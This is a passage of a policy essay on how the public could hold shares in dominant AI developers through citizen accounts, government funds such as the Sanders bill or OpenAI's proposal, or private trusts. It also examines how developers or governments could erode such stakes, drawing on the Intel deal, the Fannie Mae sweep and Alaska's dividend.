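A better rule than either extreme would let people sell a small part of their holding each year, perhaps 3%, and require the company to pay regular dividends once it no longer needed outside capital. After 15 years people would still own at least 63% of their original shares and would have received some cash. The rule would also have to ban contracts to hand over the shares later, or lenders would buy poor people's future rights at a discount.

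### Would millions of owners protect their shares?

The best political argument for giving shares to citizens is that a government or company would hesitate to take property from millions of voters. The Treasury hoped for a related effect from its rules on donated stock, writing that families might "feel that they have a stake in the fate of the corporation".

Owning even a small amount of stock can change how people vote. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) gave randomly chosen Israelis financial assets to trade before the 2015 election, and these people became about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to vote for parties that favoured the peace process. Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila (2016) found that Finns who received shares when their telephone cooperatives became ordinary companies moved towards right-of-centre parties. The Finnish case is closer to Musk's gift, because the new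 owners hadn't chosen to invest.

These studies suggest that shareholders come to care about markets and business. They don't show that people would notice a controlling owner taking money out of a particular company, or do anything about it.

Suppose Musk diverted $100 billion from SpaceX to a business of his own. A child with two shares would lose about $15. Few parents would spend an afternoon reading company accounts over $15, let alone hire a lawyer. Even if they wanted to sue, SpaceX's 3% ownership threshold for derivative suits would stop them.

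Small investors rarely vote. Brav, Cain and Zytnick (2022), in *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process*, found that ordinary investors in American companies voted about 32% of their shares, and that only about 12% of their accounts voted. Most of those investors had chosen their shares, so turnout would probably be lower among families given a share they hadn't asked for.

Millions of owners might also defend the developer when they shouldn't. A $100 billion tax on SpaceX would cost a child with two shares the same $15 but raise about $300 for every American. Most families would gain from the tax if the government spent the money reasonably well. The company could still run advertisements warning that Congress was about to raid children's savings, and these might work. It could use the same argument against an expensive safety law.

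The political argument is much stronger when each person has a lot to lose and the owners are already organised. Alaska Natives had formed a statewide federation before the 1971 settlement, and it helped persuade Congress to extend the ban on selling shares. Only about 80,000 people were shareholders, but the corporations held their land. In British Columbia, about 25 times as many people received free shares, but most had C$30 worth of stock and no organisation, and they had little influence over what happened to their company.

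Widespread ownership would probably help most against a law that openly cancelled everyone's shares, because people would understand such a law immediately. It would help much less if a company granted an unfair licence to an affiliate. Larger stakes would give families more reason to pay attention, but they would still need someone with the time and money to investigate for them.

### Who is left out

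The SpaceX gift would leave out about 270 million American adults, including nearly everyone who earns a wage. A 40-year-old whose job disappeared would get nothing, and her daughter normally couldn't withdraw any money until the year she turned 18. Children need a Social Security number to qualify for an account, but they don't have to be citizens. The word "currently" also seems to exclude children who join later, and the Treasury expects to add about 2 million a year.

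Also giving every American adult one new share would dilute SpaceX's existing owners by only about 2%, but the company would have to deliver those shares another way because adults can't open Trump Accounts.

People in other countries are much harder to include. SpaceX sells its services around the world, and its AI models could replace workers in India or Brazil as easily as in Texas. But giving each of the world's 8.2 billion people one new share would take about 39% of the enlarged company. If SpaceX and Musk instead split their promised 140 million shares among everyone, each person would get about $2.18 of stock, which could easily be less than the cost of running an account to hold it.

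## What happens when a public fund or trust holds the shares?

One fund can hold shares for a whole country without opening an account for every citizen. It can also afford lawyers and own enough of a company to bring suits that small shareholders can't. But a developer that wants to escape the public's claim only has to win over the few people who run the fund.

A government can accept shares as a gift, negotiate for them or take them by law. The United States has recently produced an example or a proposal of each:

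| | OpenAI's proposal | The Intel deal | Senator Sanders's bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the public gets the shares | Companies donate them | The government exchanges grants for them | A tax takes them |
| Size of the stake | 5% | 9.9% | 50% |
| Who votes the shares | Not announced | The Commerce Department, usually as Intel's board recommends | A new federal commission |
| What citizens can demand | Not announced | Nothing | Nothing until Congress votes to pay them |

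### OpenAI's proposed Public Wealth Fund

In April 2026, OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a Public Wealth Fund. AI companies would donate shares to a common pool and citizens would receive the economic benefit, according to The Next Web (2026). Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promoted the idea to Trump administration officials and to leaders of both parties in Congress.

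By July OpenAI was in talks to give the US government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. The talks were very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). OpenAI wanted every leading American developer to give shares, but Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic hadn't indicated they would.

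The two sides don't appear to have reached an agreement since then. At the $1.25 trillion valuation Nairametrics reported in November, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion.

Policymakers would have to decide who holds the shares. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, pointed out in June that no legal mechanism for a public stake existed. Fortune (2026) cites a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to use the shares for Trump Accounts. Unless Congress passes a law on what the shares are for, a later administration might sell them and spend the money on something else.

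If OpenAI issued new shares to the government, part of the gift would come from a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. Its stake would fall from roughly 22% to 20.9%, a loss of nearly $14 billion. The private owners could prevent that loss by donating some of their own shares instead.

### What the government negotiated with Intel

The US government had promised the chipmaker Intel grants, and in August 2025 it required shares in return for the unpaid portion. Intel's official summary of the deal, *Form 8-K* (2025), describes an exchange of up to 433.3 million shares for about $8.9 billion. The Commerce Department received 274.6 million of them for $5.7 billion, or $20.74 each. The other 158.7 million went into escrow, to be released at $20 each as the government pays Intel for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military.

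The government has done very well from its Intel investment. Intel's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) covers a sale of 242 million new shares at $95 each in August 2026. At that price, the government's first 274.6 million shares were worth $26.1 billion. The sale lowered the government's percentage stake unless it bought some of the new shares, and Intel's summary of its deal with the government lists no pre-emptive right or top-up to prevent this.

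The government also has a warrant to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes the chips, falls below 51% within five years. At $95 a share, the government would then gain $18 billion from the warrant, mostly at the other shareholders' expense. Intel's owners therefore have a strong reason to keep the foundries.

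An AI developer could give the public a similar warrant that takes effect if the developer stops owning most of the business that holds its best models. This would discourage the sales and spin-offs that can leave a public stake worthless. Licensing the models to an affiliate for a token fee wouldn't trigger the warrant unless the contract covered licences too. A five-year term would also be far too short for a company that may take 15 years to become dominant.

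The escrow terms are oddly favourable to the government. If it hasn't made all the Secure Enclave payments when the programme ends, for whatever reason, it gets half of the remaining escrowed shares for nothing. Leaving aside what the chips are worth to it, the government would make more by paying nothing than by paying in full if Intel's share price was below $40, and the price was about $25 when Intel signed. The government did promise to pay on the programme's terms. A public holder dealing with a dominant developer would be very unlikely to get such a generous clause.

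The deal gives the government much less power as a voter. The Commerce Department must vote for the directors and proposals that Intel's board recommends, and against any others. If the government has 9.9% of the votes and all shareholders vote, those who want to replace the board need about 55.5% of the remaining votes.

The department can vote freely on anything that would break the agreement or damage Intel's relationship with the government. It can defend its own contract, but it can't help other shareholders remove directors who have overpaid an insider's company. The rule has a good purpose, to stop politicians from running Intel, but at an AI developer with a controlling owner it would give the public's votes to the board that owner had chosen.

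The stake's legal basis is also uncertain. Intel warns that Congress, the courts or a later administration could decide that the deal was unauthorised. One shareholder has sued the directors in Delaware, alleging that no law allowed the stake and that the government got it through threats. Ordinary citizens probably can't enforce the deal, since Intel's *Warrant and Common Stock Agreement* (2025) has a section headed "No Third Party Beneficiaries".

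### How the Sanders bill would take half of each company

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, released the text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. The bill is unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call (2026), and Sanders will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. But it addresses many of the ways a company could shrink a public stake.

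The bill imposes a tax that companies pay in shares. It covers any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Both chipmakers and AI developers would therefore pay it. To stop a company from shifting AI profits to another division, the bill would require it to separate its other businesses from its AI business within 90 days, which is a very short time to split up a company like Google.

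After each company pays the tax, the public fund must hold 50% of its shares. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more to the fund. If it later issued 20 shares to investors, it would also have to issue 20 to the fund, which would then hold 120 of 240. The same rule applies to new shares issued to staff.

The fund receives the same proportion of every class of shares, including any that carry ten votes each. If a controlling owner had 82% of a developer's votes, as Musk does at SpaceX, the fund would therefore have 50% of the votes and the owner's share would fall to 41%. The fund could then block a cash-out merger or any other decision that needed a majority of all the votes.

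Several clauses deal with evasion. The company must issue the shares even if its charter limits the number of shares or requires someone's approval. If it bought back 20 of its 100 shares just before the tax applied, it would apparently still owe the fund 100. A company that underpays must bring the fund's stake up to at least 60%, so one with 100 original shares would owe 150 new ones. The government can also treat a company as American for tax purposes if it moves its headquarters abroad but keeps largely the same owners.

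The bill would also reach shares that a developer issued in an AI subsidiary. This closes one of the gaps in an ordinary top-up.

Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that companies, rather than the federal government, would bear any losses. Taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund's value would fall with the share price.

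The private owners would lose half of what they had, and raising money from new investors would become very expensive. If a developer sold $20 billion of shares to pay for a data centre, it would have to give the fund another $20 billion of shares. The existing private owners would gain only if the data centre added more than $40 billion to the company's value. A rich developer could avoid this cost by paying for the data centre from its own profits, which would give it a large advantage over a young one.

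### Gaps in the bill

The tax applies when a company issues "equity interests", which the bill defines as stock or an interest in a partnership. Ordinary debt isn't included, and convertible debt is included only once the lender exchanges it for shares. The company would then owe the fund a matching number of shares.

A contract for a share of revenue would never trigger the tax. Suppose the example company earns $100 billion in revenue and $50 billion in profit, and promises 20% of its revenue to the controlling owner's affiliate. The fund would still own half the shares, but profit would fall to $30 billion. The fund's board representatives could oppose such a contract, and the public would have to depend on their judgement because the tax would not apply.

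Citizens would have no right to be paid either. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, on direct payments and on needs such as health care and housing. But Congress would have to pass a separate law to release the money, so a developer could stop the payments just by persuading Congress not to pass it.

The source of the cash is also unclear. The fund's half of the example company would be worth $400 billion, so the fund would pay out $20 billion a year. To provide that, the company would have to pay $40 billion in dividends, because the private owners would receive the other half. If the company earned $50 billion in profit, it would have only $10 billion left to invest.

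The fund could sell shares instead. The bill prevents payouts from requiring a sale, but it doesn't forbid sales. A fund that started with 50% of a company and sold 5% of its remaining shares each year would have about 23% left after 15 years. Commissioners friendly with the developer could also sell the fund's shares to insiders. Banning sales, or requiring court approval for large ones, would be an easy improvement.

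Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, enough to pay each American a $1,000 dividend every year. Those dividends would use about $340 billion of the $350 billion annual payout, leaving very little for health care, education or housing.

The bill would also protect the fund's representatives on company boards from liability when they advance the fund's goals of worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Without this protection, shareholders could sue them for putting safety ahead of profit. But a director who approved an unfair contract with the controlling owner could also try to use the protection by claiming to have promoted safety, so the bill should make an exception for deals with insiders.

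### Who could dismiss the people who vote?

A commission inside the Treasury Department would control the fund's votes. The President would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and three from lists provided by the Speaker of the House. No more than four members could belong to the same party. Members would serve for five years and couldn't work for any of the companies for five years afterwards.

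Under Sanders's bill, the President could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Eleven days after Sanders released the bill, the Supreme Court struck down a rule with the same wording. It held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), by six votes to three, that the President can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President, so he must be able to remove the people who exercise it for him.

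The ruling arguably wouldn't apply to Sanders's commission. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, while the commission would vote shares as any investor does. The Court left open whether Congress can protect officials who have no executive power.

But the Court also said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The commission would use shares taken by law to push private companies towards goals Congress set. Courts would probably treat that as executive power, though the ruling doesn't discuss a body that votes shares.

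The commission is unlikely to qualify for the exception the Court has made for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court ruled for a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss. The Congressional Research Service interprets the ruling as upholding the governors' protection from dismissal because of the bank's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling narrow and says the administration had failed to let the governor argue her case. A new commission would have no history comparable to the bank's.

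A President allied with a dominant developer could therefore probably dismiss all seven commissioners. The Senate would have to approve any replacements, but the developer might prefer the seats to stay empty. If nobody could vote the fund's half of the shares, a controlling owner with 41% of all the votes would again have 82% of the votes that could be cast. The bill doesn't set a quorum, so the President might also be able to keep one friendly commissioner and let that person vote all the fund's shares.

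The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond to *Slaughter* by requiring a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. Requiring five of the seven commissioners to agree would stop one friendly commissioner from controlling the fund, but it would make it easier to leave the commission unable to act. The law should therefore specify how the shares count when nobody can vote them. They could count as votes against any merger, charter change or large contract with the controlling owner until the commission has enough members.

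### How a private trust would differ

A company could give shares to a private trust for the public instead. *Slaughter* wouldn't apply, because the trustees wouldn't be federal officers. But the government would have to stay out of choosing them. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated the passenger railway Amtrak as part of the government for constitutional purposes, because Congress had created it to serve public goals and the government kept the power to appoint most of its directors.

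The developer can't cancel an irrevocable trust. The beneficiaries can sue a trustee who breaks its terms, and in most American states any of them can ask a court to remove a trustee for a serious breach. A rule like SpaceX's 3% threshold wouldn't block a suit against the trustee, and if the trust held 5% of the developer, a new trustee would meet the threshold and could then sue the developer. Each citizen would have little money at stake, but courts can let people recover the costs of a useful case from the trust.

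The trust deed has to identify the beneficiaries clearly. In 1986 an English court rejected a trust that let its trustees choose among the inhabitants of West Yorkshire, about 2.5 million people, because the group was too large for the trust to be workable. A court would be more likely to uphold a trust that paid the same amount each year to everyone on an official list of residents. Such a trust would also include children born later, whom the Alaska settlement at first left out. If the trust were a charity, it wouldn't need named beneficiaries, but citizens would usually lose their right to sue and have to rely on an attorney general to enforce it.

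The deed can also appoint a protector, an outside person or body with the power to dismiss trustees or veto a sale of the shares. Suppose the trust can give up any of its rights only if the trustees, the protector and a court all agree. If the developer has a 30% chance of capturing each of them, and those chances are independent, it has only a 2.7% chance of capturing all three.

The real chance would be higher, since a developer powerful enough to influence judges could probably influence a protector too. Pension funds and universities in several states would make better protectors than people who all depended on the same government or company. The developer shouldn't be able to choose their successors.

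Ordinary trust law could undo a badly drafted trust. American trustees usually have a duty to diversify, so they might have to sell most of their shares in a single AI developer unless the deed removed that duty. Many states also let trustees with enough discretion move the assets into a new trust with different terms (called decanting), which the deed should forbid.

It should also prevent the developer's shareholders from changing the trust. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors rather than holding wealth for the public, lacks this protection. Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of its stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

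Nobody elects the trustees. That would be hard to defend if they had half the votes in every large AI company, but it is a smaller problem if the trust has 5% and can veto a few kinds of insider deal.

### Can a government regulate a company it partly owns?

A government that owns part of a developer may lose money if it delays the developer's models. Axios makes this point about OpenAI's proposed gift. Tom's Hardware reported the proposal days after Washington had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, or $125 billion, a government with a 5% stake would lose $6.25 billion, and one with a 50% stake would lose $62.5 billion.

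Governments already have a similar conflict because they tax profits. The US corporate tax rate is 21%, so the Treasury gets up to 21 cents of each extra dollar of profit. A 5% stake adds a claim on about 4 cents of that dollar, and a 50% stake about 40 cents. The objection therefore seems fairly weak against OpenAI's proposal and much stronger against Sanders's.

Owning shares can also give a government a reason to favour particular companies, whereas a general profits tax applies to their competitors too. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the US government's stake in Intel partly because he expected politics to influence the company's decisions. Intel warns investors that the government both owns its shares and has power over the laws that affect it, and that this could put off business partners. The company earned 76% of its 2024 revenue outside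 the United States, where governments might impose extra rules on it because the US government is a part-owner.

Sanders's bill removes one temptation by forbidding the fund to rescue a failing AI company, though Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money. A private trust would remove most of the direct conflict of interest, since the government would own no shares. The government could instead hold shares but vote only on share issues, mergers and deals with insiders. The public could then protect its stake without politicians choosing the managers or deciding which models to release.

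### Owning part of every competitor

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, warns that Sanders's plan would slow innovation. One possible reason is that a fund that owned half of every large AI company would gain less from competition between them.

If a price cut made one developer worth $10 billion more and a rival worth $15 billion less, an investor who owned half of the first company and none of the second would gain $5 billion. A fund that owned half of both would lose $2.5 billion, so it would have a financial reason to oppose the price cut even though customers would benefit.

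The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary investment funds reduce competition when they own shares in competing companies. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) found that airline tickets cost about 3% to 7% more because large investors owned shares in competing airlines. *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone, 2022) re-examined the data and found no such effect.

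A public fund also differs from an ordinary investor because its beneficiaries buy the companies' products, so lower prices may be worth more to them than the profits lost as a result. Sanders's bill makes fair competition one of the fund's goals and forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate how rival companies compete.

Less competition might be useful where developers are racing to release dangerous models. In the race model by Bova and colleagues, firms take more risks the more they mind losing, and a shareholder that owned half of every competitor would mind much less which one won. But the ban on coordination could stop the fund from acting on this. If the fund's representatives asked every developer to delay the same kind of model, a company could argue that the representatives were coordinating competitors. The bill should say whether joint safety measures are allowed.

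### Is 5% enough?

The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* calls OpenAI's proposal a bad bargain, either based on hype or "not nearly enough to cover the damage". At the November valuation, 5% of OpenAI is worth about $184 for each American. A fund that paid out 5% of its value a year would give each person about $9. Even if OpenAI became 20 times as valuable and the fund kept its full 5% stake, the annual payment would be only about $184. Gifts from other developers would add to this, but 5% of the industry would replace lost wages only if the industry became enormously valuable.

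Sanders wants the public to get votes as well as money. He argues that the public, rather than billionaires "behind closed doors in Silicon Valley", should decide the future of AI. On this view, a nonvoting stake would defeat much of the purpose of public ownership, and 5% of the votes would give the public little power against a controlling owner.

He is right that a small shareholder can't set a company's direction. But even half the votes would do little for the public if a President allied with the developer could dismiss the people who cast them. Special rights can also give a shareholder power without half the shares. The OpenAI Foundation owns about 22% of OpenAI, but its special rights let it appoint the whole board.

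A public trust with 5% of a company could have the right to veto cash-out mergers, sales of new shares at low prices, and insider deals. These vetoes should cost an honest owner very little, whereas raising the public's stake in OpenAI from 5% to 50% would cost the other owners about $560 billion at the November valuation.

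## Can a dominant developer or its government cancel the public's shares?

Vetoes and top-ups protect the public only while courts enforce them and officials obey the courts. A developer can't cancel the public's shares on its own while the law protects them, but a government can, and a dominant developer might have a government's support.

### Property as a promise by the state

A share has value because the state will act against anyone who takes it from its owner. Ownership therefore also depends on a promise, and the state can break its promises more easily than a company can because no higher authority will enforce them.

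In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) studied how a state can make such promises believable. The Stuart kings of England often forced people to lend them money. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. When the year ended, he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. The Crown later cut the rate to 8% without asking them, and didn't repay them until 1628.

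A ruler can earn trust by keeping his promises for years or by accepting rules that make them very hard to break. North and Weingast think reputation often fails in an emergency, because a ruler who may not survive a war cares little about his credit ten years later. It can also fail when he finds another source of money. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun operating on a larger scale. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would similarly have less to lose by cheating its citizens.

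After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented people with money. He could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on new loans and gave him enough revenue that he had less reason to default. He also knew that two recent kings had lost their thrones.

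Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% by the 1730s. Lenders had evidently come to trust the government, though we can't tell from one country's history which reform mattered most. *1688 and All That* objects that English property was already fairly secure from the thirteenth century. That weakens the claim that 1688 made property in general safe, but the Stuarts had clearly been cheating their lenders.

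The new arrangements protected people whom Parliament represented. Between 1604 and 1914, Parliament passed more than 5,000 acts enclosing common and open land, and many poor villagers lost the use of it with little or no compensation. A state that is very reliable towards investors can therefore be much less reliable towards everyone else. This is a serious problem for a public stake, because most of its owners would not be investors.

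### Why the powerful can't bind their later selves

The economist Daron Acemoglu explains in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) why bargaining doesn't solve this. Under the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements will reach an efficient outcome, whoever starts with the legal rights. If the theorem applied to politics, rulers and citizens would always agree on the policies that produce the most wealth and then divide the gains.

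Acemoglu objects that nobody can enforce an agreement against whoever controls the state. A ruler who keeps his power can take back what he promised. If he gives up power in return for a pension, the citizens can stop paying it.

Suppose a developer that controls the government could gain $300 billion by cancelling the public's shares, which are worth $400 billion to the public. The public could pay the developer $350 billion to leave the shares alone, and both would be better off than if the developer cancelled them. But the developer could take the money and cancel the shares anyway, so the public would be unwise to pay.

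A laboratory experiment, *The Political Coase Theorem*, supports the theory. Players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when doing so meant handing over political power. A laboratory game is only weak evidence of how states behave, but the result fits what happened in England.

Acemoglu's argument applies to shares as much as to contracts. Shares help mainly while the developer is influential but doesn't yet control everything, because other shareholders may oppose a law cancelling the public's shares if it could be used against them next. They would have the same role as Parliament's lenders in England.

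Whether other shareholders help the public resist a cancellation depends on whether they feel threatened too. A law that cancelled only "shares issued without payment" would hit the public and leave pension funds and foreign investors unharmed. Special rights make this problem worse, because a statute can easily single out a separate class with its own vetoes and top-up rights. Ordinary shares are safer from a hostile government but have less protection against a controlling owner. A public holder could reduce the problem by owning ordinary shares and putting its special rights in a separate contract. It would then still have the shares if a law cancelled the contract.

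### What American law protects

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. This protects shares that belong to a child or a private trust, since they are private property. But the owner can't refuse the taking, only be paid for it. If the government took the public's 50 million shares in the example company at $800 each, it would owe $40 billion, and the public would lose any later growth, as it would in a cash-out merger.

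The compensation would also come from the Treasury, so the public would largely be compensating itself through its taxes. If the government cancelled the shares, the private owners would own the whole company and be $40 billion richer.

The government might owe shareholders nothing for a law that lowers the value of their shares without taking them away. Taxes generally don't count as takings. For many other laws, judges apply the Supreme Court's decision in *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978) and consider how much the owner lost, what kind of action the government took and how far it upset "investment-backed expectations". People who got their shares free might have trouble showing that they had such expectations, since they invested nothing.

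Shares that the government owns have much less protection. Congress can let officials sell them cheaply or return them to the company, and citizens usually can't sue. In *Valley Forge Christian College v. Americans United* (1982), taxpayers challenged the federal government's transfer of a 77-acre property to a religious college at no charge. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue because they had suffered no injury of their own.

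A benefit that exists only in a statute is weaker still, because Congress can repeal it. Ephram Nestor paid Social Security taxes for 19 years, but the government stopped his pension after deporting him for having once been a Communist. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court held that his contributions hadn't given him a property right to the payments. An annual AI dividend created by statute would be at least as easy to end, and the payments in the Sanders bill wouldn't begin until Congress voted for them.

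A court can rule against the government and still award investors nothing. The U.S. government once promised to repay its bonds in gold of a fixed value, and Congress cancelled that promise in 1933. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress had no power to cancel the government's own promise, but that the bondholder had shown no loss for which he could recover money.

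### How the Treasury took Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's profits

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are shareholder-owned companies that guarantee American mortgages. In 2012 the government took nearly all their future profits without cancelling any shares.

Both companies were close to collapse in 2008. Congress created a regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), and allowed it to run them as a conservator, an official manager for a company in trouble. The Treasury agreed to make $100 billion available to them, and later much more. In return, it received senior preferred shares, with an annual dividend of 10% on the money the companies had drawn, and warrants to buy 79.9% of each company's common shares for almost nothing. Someone who owned 5% of the common shares would own about 1% after the Treasury used its warrants.

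The companies sometimes had to borrow from the Treasury to pay the dividend they owed it. On 17 August 2012, the FHFA and the Treasury replaced the 10% dividend with one equal to each company's entire net worth above a small reserve, a change that became known as the net worth sweep. Both were parts of the government, and no one represented the other shareholders when they agreed to the change.

The companies paid the Treasury $130 billion in 2013, when the old terms would have required $19 billion, according to the appeal opinion in *Fairholme Funds, Inc v. Federal Housing Finance Agency*, published on FindLaw. By the end of 2022 they had paid $151.2 billion more than they would have under the old terms. Their profits are now added to the amount the Treasury must receive before other shareholders get anything, instead of being paid as a cash dividend.

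The government has a reasonable defence, since the shareholders would probably have lost everything without the rescue, and the new terms ended the circular borrowing. But two weeks before the change, the Treasury and the FHFA received a report showing that the companies had earned more than the 10% dividend in the latest quarter. The jury in the later trial heard that the two agencies then made a "renewed push" for the sweep.

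An AI developer's board could do something similar by issuing preferred shares with a claim on all future profits, unless the public had a veto over any class of shares that ranks ahead of its own. Even that veto might not bind a conservator whose powers came from a statute.

### What the shareholders got back

Shareholders asked the courts to undo the sweep. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the 2008 law let the FHFA act in the public's interest even when this hurt the companies. The agency could reasonably have thought the sweep served that interest, and the law barred courts from interfering with a conservator acting within its powers.

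Other shareholders argued that the government had taken their property without compensation. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such claims, rejected this in 2022. According to its later opinion on FindLaw, it reasoned that the companies had lost the right to exclude the government from their net worth once the 2008 law allowed a takeover, so the companies had no property interest on which the shareholders could base their claim. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2023 (SCOTUSblog, *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. United States*). The Federal Circuit rejected a similar suit in August 2025 (Orrick, *Federal appellate sides with Fannie and Freddie in shareholder suit*, 2025).

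This reasoning could greatly affect owners of AI shares. Congress might sensibly let a regulator take over an AI developer in an emergency, such as after a model causes a disaster. If Congress copied the 2008 law, courts might find that the developer's shareholders had lost their property right years before the government took anything. Such a law should say that a takeover doesn't end shareholders' right to compensation.

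The shareholders did win one claim. In 2023 a jury found that the FHFA had broken the duty of good faith implied in each company's contract with its shareholders, and awarded $612.4 million, which grew to $812 million with interest. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the judgment on 24 July 2026, according to Orrick's *D.C. Circuit affirms $812M judgment against FHFA over Net Worth Sweep* (2026), and declined in October to rehear the case. KTMC (2026), the shareholders' law firm, says this was the only successful claim among the many lawsuits over the sweep.

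The $812 million is about 0.5% of the extra money that the companies had paid by 2022, though the Treasury's warrants would have entitled it to much of that money anyway. The award was low mainly because the plaintiffs based their claim on the fall in the shares' total value on the day of the announcement, about $1.6 billion. The shares were already cheap because few investors expected the companies to recover so well. The public would have the same problem if a government took the public's AI shares just before a breakthrough. One group of shareholders wanted to claim $48 billion on a different basis, but the courts did not let them.

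The D.C. Circuit also explained that the award doesn't stop the FHFA from imposing another sweep. The shareholders won partly because the first sweep was unprecedented. If the agency sold new shares and then imposed a second one, the buyers couldn't claim it was unexpected.

The Treasury's claim on the two companies is now worth roughly $388 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*. That is about $1,140 per American. If the Treasury converted the claim into common stock, the investor Michael Burry thinks existing common shareholders could be diluted by at least 90%. If the Treasury gave up the claim, those shareholders would gain at taxpayers' expense, and ordinary taxpayers would probably have no right to sue.

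The Trump administration wants to sell part of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to private investors. Inman's *Fannie, Freddie build net worths for Q2 2025 public offering* (2025) reports a plan to sell about 5% of the shares for $25 billion to $30 billion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said he expects to deal with the companies' ownership in 2027 or 2028. Critics quoted in KIOS's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026) warn that a sale could earn billions for some of the President's supporters.

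KIOS also reports that the FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, dismissed many of the companies' directors and made himself chairman of both. Federal law bars the FHFA's director from holding a position at either company, though the agency maintains that he has the authority. Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist and one of the directors Pulte dismissed, considers the move legally dubious. A President who wanted to control a public AI fund might try the same thing.

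### How Alaska cut its oil dividend

Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's oil wealth fund but not the dividend residents receive from it. Since 1976 the constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its oil royalties and certain other mineral income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state can invest the fund's principal but can't spend it. Under a separate law, the state has paid nearly every resident a dividend since 1982, using a formula based on the fund's income.

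Oil prices fell sharply after 2014, and Alaska had a deficit of billions of dollars. In 2016 the dividend formula would have paid out about $1.36 billion, or roughly $2,050 for each resident. Governor Bill Walker vetoed $666 million of it, and residents received $1,022 each.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, arguing that the law required the state to transfer the dividend money whether or not the legislature approved it each year. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017). The constitution generally forbids the state from reserving revenue for a particular purpose in advance. The 1976 amendment made an exception for putting money into the fund, but the court found no exception for paying the fund's income to residents. The legislature must therefore approve the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it.

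Alaska had schools and police to pay for, and Governor Bill Walker thought that smaller dividends would help keep the programme going. Nobody had bribed or captured anyone. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83% of voters had opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. The state still put other spending ahead of the dividend, and residents received only $1,000 each in 2025, when the fund held more than $80 billion.

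Alaska Native corporations have also cut their dividends in bad years, but a governor can't veto those dividends, because the money belongs to the corporation and then to its shareholders. A public AI fund could combine the two approaches through a founding law that gives each resident a debt claim every year for an equal part of, say, 4% of the fund's average value. Residents could then sue for the money. In most places this guarantee would need a constitutional clause, since legislators could repeal an ordinary law in the next recession.

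### Constitutions, private owners, foreign custodians and diversification

The public could protect its holding from the government in four main ways. None of them protects it against everything.

| Protection | Main cost | What it doesn't survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A constitutional clause | It is very hard to pass, and mistakes are hard to fix | Judges who won't enforce it, or a party large enough to rewrite it |
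| Millions of private owners | Accounts are expensive to run, and people may sell | A government that pressures people to give up their shares |
| Trusts and custodians in several countries | Fees, taxes and less democratic control | Cancellation by the country where the company is incorporated |
| Selling some shares to buy other assets | The public gains less if the developer succeeds | A general collapse of property rights |

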